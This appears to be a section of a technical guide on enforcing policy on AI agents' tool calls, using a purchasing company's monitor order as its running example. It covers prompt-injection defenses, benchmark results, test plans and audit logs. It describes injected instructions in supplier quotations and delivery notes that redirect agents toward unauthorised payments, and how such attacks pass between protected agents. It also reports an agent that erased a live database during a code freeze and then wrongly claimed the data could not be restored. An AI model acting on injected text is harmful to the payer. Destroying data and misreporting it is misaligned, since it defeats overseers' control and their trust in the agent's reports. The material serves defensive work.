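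The company can remove such tools, but it might overlook one. If the payment service accepts only tokens issued to the gateway, an overlooked tool can't pay anyone. The payment service can also compare the amount and the receiving account with the manager's approval. It has no record of the company's budget, but it doesn't need to repeat the whole policy check.

For the monitor order, the company could divide the checks like this:

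| Place | Information available | Main checks | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The whole tool call, the task and the agent's earlier calls | The task allows this tool, the fields are complete and nobody has cancelled the task | What other agents have spent |
| Company gateway | The amount, payee and order number, with answers from the decision point and task register | The budget, the supplier's status and the manager's approval | Whether a payment took another route |
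| Supplier | The signed order, its own prices and the company's account | The signature, quantity and price, and whether the order is a repeat | The company's budget, or whether the manager wants the monitors |
| Payment service | The token, amount and receiving account | The token belongs to the gateway, and the payment matches the approval | Whether the monitors exist |

A firewall can close some side routes by blocking every destination the agent doesn't need. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper on Cloudflare's blog, Silverlock points out that network controls can usually identify a connection's destination but not the operation inside it, whereas a harness can distinguish reading a record from updating it. Silverlock wants both, because a request that exploits a bug in the harness would still have to pass the firewall. However, if both rely on the same policy, a wrong limit in it would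 defeat both.

### CaMeL and Progent in 2025

Researchers often test rules enforced outside the model on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals for an attacker, who hides instructions in the data the agent reads. Researchers measure how often the attacker succeeds and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

CaMeL, from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, divides the agent's work between two models. For the monitor order, the first model would read only the manager's message and write a short program that requests quotations, extracts the prices and places an order if a price is low enough. The second model would read the quotations but have no tools. A line in a quotation demanding a $2,000 deposit couldn't add a payment to the program. But the line could still make the second model return a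 false bank account, so CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and applies rules to it before every tool call.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that CaMeL's main configuration completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Across six configurations, the drop in task completion ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

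The system in *Progent* (2025) is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks the name and arguments of every tool call against rules that a model writes from the user's request. The model can revise the rules during the task. Before new rules take effect, a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether they only narrow the old ones. If they don't, somebody has to approve them. This comparison is possible because Progent's rule language is simple, and it isn't always possible with rules written in Rego.

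With GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test automatically approved every revision that widened the rules. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the revisions needed approval, so the reviewer's workload may be tolerable. Yu and colleagues report that the agent completed 76.3% of tasks with Progent and 79.4% without it.

### Results from 2026

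*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, which records every message and tool call and what each depended on. The researchers tried two sets of rules with it. The stricter set, from a system called FIDES, blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. The other checks whether the user requested the action and where its target came from.

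Yu and colleagues, whose company developed NOMOS, turn a written policy into fixed rules before the agent starts. They also ran Progent on the same banking tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents that assign work to each other.

| Rules | Test | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, FIDES rules | GPT-4o, all of AgentDojo | 14.1% to 0.6% | 83.7% to 33.2% | Average run rose from 5.9 to 10.2 seconds |
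| FORGE, origin rules | Same | 14.1% to 0.9% | 83.7% to 62.5% | Average run rose from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds |
| Progent, run by Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, banking only | 46.5% to 5.6% | 79.2% to 62.5% | Extra model calls to write and revise rules |
| NOMOS | Same | 46.5% to 0.0% | 79.2% to 70.8% | Microseconds per decision |
| CaMeL in each agent | Average of five models, multi-agent AgentDojo | 12.9% to 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer on a separate benchmark | Tool descriptions must specify the format of results |
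| CaMeL across agents | Same | 12.9% to 0.0% | 24.8 points fewer on the same separate benchmark | Same |

The table isn't a ranking, because the models and tests differ. The baseline agent in the FORGE comparison also already had a simple protection, a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

A purchasing agent has to read suppliers' quotations, so the FIDES rules would block it from ordering afterwards. The origin rules would allow the monitor order but block the deposit, because the manager never requested it and the account number came from the quotation. Yet even under these rules, the agent completed a quarter fewer tasks than it would have without them. That is a large loss for office work, though perhaps acceptable if the rules applied only to payments.

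Vague requests caused most of Progent's failures in the test by Yu and colleagues. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't name the account, so rules based on the request couldn't specify the payee. NOMOS allowed only payees that the user had named or paid before. It blocked those attacks, but in one of the two tasks it also blocked the genuine payment, because the account number appeared only in the bill. Kodathala's gateway likewise blocked a legitimate first-time payment. The purchasing company can avoid this problem by having its finance department register a supplier's account before the first order.

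The count of zero successful attacks for NOMOS also leaves out some injected payments that went through. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the injected payment to someone the user had paid before. The policy permits such a payment, and the benchmark doesn't count it as a successful attack because the money didn't reach the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues show how attacks can succeed even when each agent is protected separately. If the purchasing agent copies a supplier's delivery note into its message to the freight agent, the freight agent receives the note as part of its instructions, even though the purchasing agent treated it as data. A command hidden in the note can then change what the freight agent does. Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents worked this way. The extended version sends instructions and data in separate fields, and its interpreter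 rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, this extra separation lowered the task completion rate by less than one point on average.

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection, so the benchmark can't show whether the rules would have stopped them. The model might still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested adapted attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard, a filter for malicious text. No prepared attack succeeded, but 8.2% of the adapted ones did, and the filter cut completed tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. PIGuard doesn't apply rules to tool calls, but the result is a reason to distrust any zero success rate based on prepared attacks. Vague tasks were again the most vulnerable. On banking tasks with an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases where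 the user left the action open and 13.9% where the user specified everything.

A simpler measure is to have a model choose the tools for a task beforehand and remove the rest. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results for this filter from AgentDojo's published logs. Attacks succeeded in 6.5% of cases, and the filter did not reduce the number of completed tasks. This is a sensible start for a company with no rules yet. The paper also warns against judging new rules by replaying old logs, because a replay can't show whether a live agent would get around a block or find another way to finish the task.

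### Eight tests for the monitor order

The company should test the checks separately from the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the run, as if the attack on the model had already succeeded. The company can do the same with a script that sends its own test requests.

Testing should begin with a valid order that the systems must accept, since a gateway that refuses everything would pass every other test. This kind of fault occurred when Yu and colleagues had a model turn a policy into rules. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the tools for authenticating the user. Each later test changes one thing in a valid request.

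| Test | Request | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Leave `reversible` out of the question about a payment | The decision point refuses or requires confirmation, and doesn't assume that the payment is reversible |
| Unknown field | Add the limit `max_delivery_days` to the token's permission | The purchasing system refuses the order and names the field |
| Expired token | Use a token that expired ten minutes ago | The purchasing system refuses the order |
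| Wrong audience | Use a valid token for the calendar service | The purchasing system refuses the order, although the signature is genuine |
| Widened scope | Have the freight agent exchange a `freight.book` token for one that includes `orders.create` | The token service refuses or issues only `freight.book` |
| Changed amount | Get approval for $11,560, then submit $11,960 | The gateway refuses the payment and asks for a new approval |
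| Unavailable decision point | Switch it off, then submit a payment | The gateway holds the payment and reports that it has no decision |
| Direct access | From the agent's machine, send a payment straight to the payment service with the agent's own token | The payment service refuses it |

The tester should compare the reason for each refusal with the expected one. If the purchasing system rejects the calendar token because the test order lacks a supplier, the test hasn't shown that the system checks the token's audience. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, separates four questions for this purpose: whether the request has the right format, whether the things it names exist, whether policy allows it, and whether a person approved this exact action.

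A refusal message isn't enough either. After each test, somebody should confirm in the purchasing and payment systems that no order or payment exists.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes a policy, a tool or the model. Song (2026) argues in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that many changes in an agent's behaviour have causes outside the team that runs it, such as a provider retiring a model. For tests that involve a model, Song requires safety cases to pass in every repeated trial, because one success may be luck.

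### What to log

Suppose the payment service sends $11,960 although the manager approved $11,560. The approval check may have failed to stop the payment, or it may never have run. Jiang and colleagues want audit records to distinguish a violated limit from an absent check, since the two may call for different responses.

A log that contains only refusals can't do this, because a check that never ran leaves no entry. The gateway should instead list every check that the policy requires and the result of each:

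```json
{
  "request_id": "pay-7c19",
  "sequence": 20418,
  "task_id": "T-5306",
  "principal": "manager-417",
  "agent": "purchasing-agent",
  "enforced_by": "payment-gateway",
  "operation": "pay",
  "request_hash": "...",
  "policy_version": "2026-11-02",
  "checks": {
    "token": "passed",
    "payee_on_file": "passed",
    "budget": "lookup_error",
    "manager_approval": "not_run"
  },
  "decision": "deny",
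  "outcome": "not_sent"
}
```

Here the budget lookup failed, so the gateway stopped before the approval check. Song distinguishes a failed lookup from one that succeeded but found nothing, and from one that returned outdated information. If the gateway recorded all three as "no spending found", an outage would look like an untouched budget.

To find checks that never ran, the investigator should start with the payment service's own list of payments and look for the matching gateway record. For the $11,960 payment, there are five possibilities:

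- If there is no record and no gap in the sequence numbers, the payment probably took a side route.
- If a number is missing, the gateway may have checked the payment and lost the record.
- If the record contains `not_run` or `lookup_error`, the gateway let the payment through without all its checks.
- If the decision was "deny", the gateway failed to enforce it.
- If every check passed and the decision was "allow", the rule itself is wrong, or the gateway checked a different amount from the one it sent.

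The request hash helps with the last case. If the software sends exactly the request it checked, as Silverlock recommends, the hash of the payment will match the one in the log.

Kodathala's gateway also links its log entries with hashes, so anyone who checks the chain can detect an altered entry. But the chain doesn't show payments that the gateway never received. Someone with full access could also rewrite the entire chain undetected, unless the company keeps a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

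The agent's own account may help an investigator but can't replace these records. In July 2025, an agent on the Replit coding platform erased a live database during a code freeze and then claimed nobody could restore it, but according to UT Austin, the restore worked.

### False denials and missed violations

As with policy translation, overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Song's example is an update that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but does 4% worse on a compliance rule.

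Suppose the company's agents submit 10,000 orders a month, of which 50 break a rule. The checks refuse 1% of the legitimate orders and miss 4% of the violations. Each month, they refuse about 100 legitimate orders, stop 48 violations and let two through. About two-thirds of the refusals are mistakes, even though the checks handle about 99% of orders correctly.

Whether stricter rules would be better depends on how common violations are. Suppose stricter rules wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate orders but miss only 1% of violations. If a false denial costs $10 in staff time and a missed violation costs $4,000, the monthly totals are:

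| | Current rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| 50 violations a month | About $9,000 | About $5,000 |
| 5 violations a month | About $1,800 | About $3,200 |

With 50 violations a month, the stricter rules save about $4,000. With five, they cost $1,400 more than they save, because staff still have to deal with about 200 extra false denials.

Missed violations are harder to count than false denials because they look like ordinary approved orders. If two are hidden among roughly 9,850 approved orders, a random sample of 200 has about a 4% chance of including at least one.

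Planted violations are more informative. The company could submit 300 invalid orders to a test supplier that never ships anything. If the checks refuse all 300, the true miss rate for such orders is probably below 1%. But the orders need to differ in substance, because 300 copies of the expired-token test would not test whether the checks catch changed amounts. The same caution applies to the 288 attacked runs with NOMOS, which cover only 16 tasks and nine attacks, with each combination run twice.
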